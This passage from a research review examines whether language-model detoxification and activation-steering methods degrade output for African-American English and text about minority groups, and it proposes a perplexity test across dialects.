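Detoxification can pass these mistakes on to the language model. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that the methods of the time damaged a model's text more when the prompt was in African-American English or mentioned a minority identity. They traced the problem to accidental patterns in the toxicity data. The same year, Welbl and colleagues found that detoxification made models worse at predicting text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. A chatbot with this fault might answer most users well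 but give others evasive or clumsy replies, and its average toxicity and perplexity could still look fine.

Those experiments did not include activation steering, and none of the steering studies described here has run comparable tests. *A Coin Flip Per Token* warns that its classifier is biased against text with identity terms but does not measure the effect. Makarov repeats the warning from 2021 but does not test it either. Saglam and Kalogerias use BOLD, whose prompts are sorted by categories such as race, gender and religion, but report only an overall average for each method.

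DeStein could have this problem because it inherits Perspective's mistakes, and toxification reversal could have it because its negative prefix may also suppress harmless discussions of race. This would be easy to test by measuring how much steering raises the model's perplexity on human-written text in several dialects and on harmless text about different groups, then comparing those increases with the one for ordinary text.
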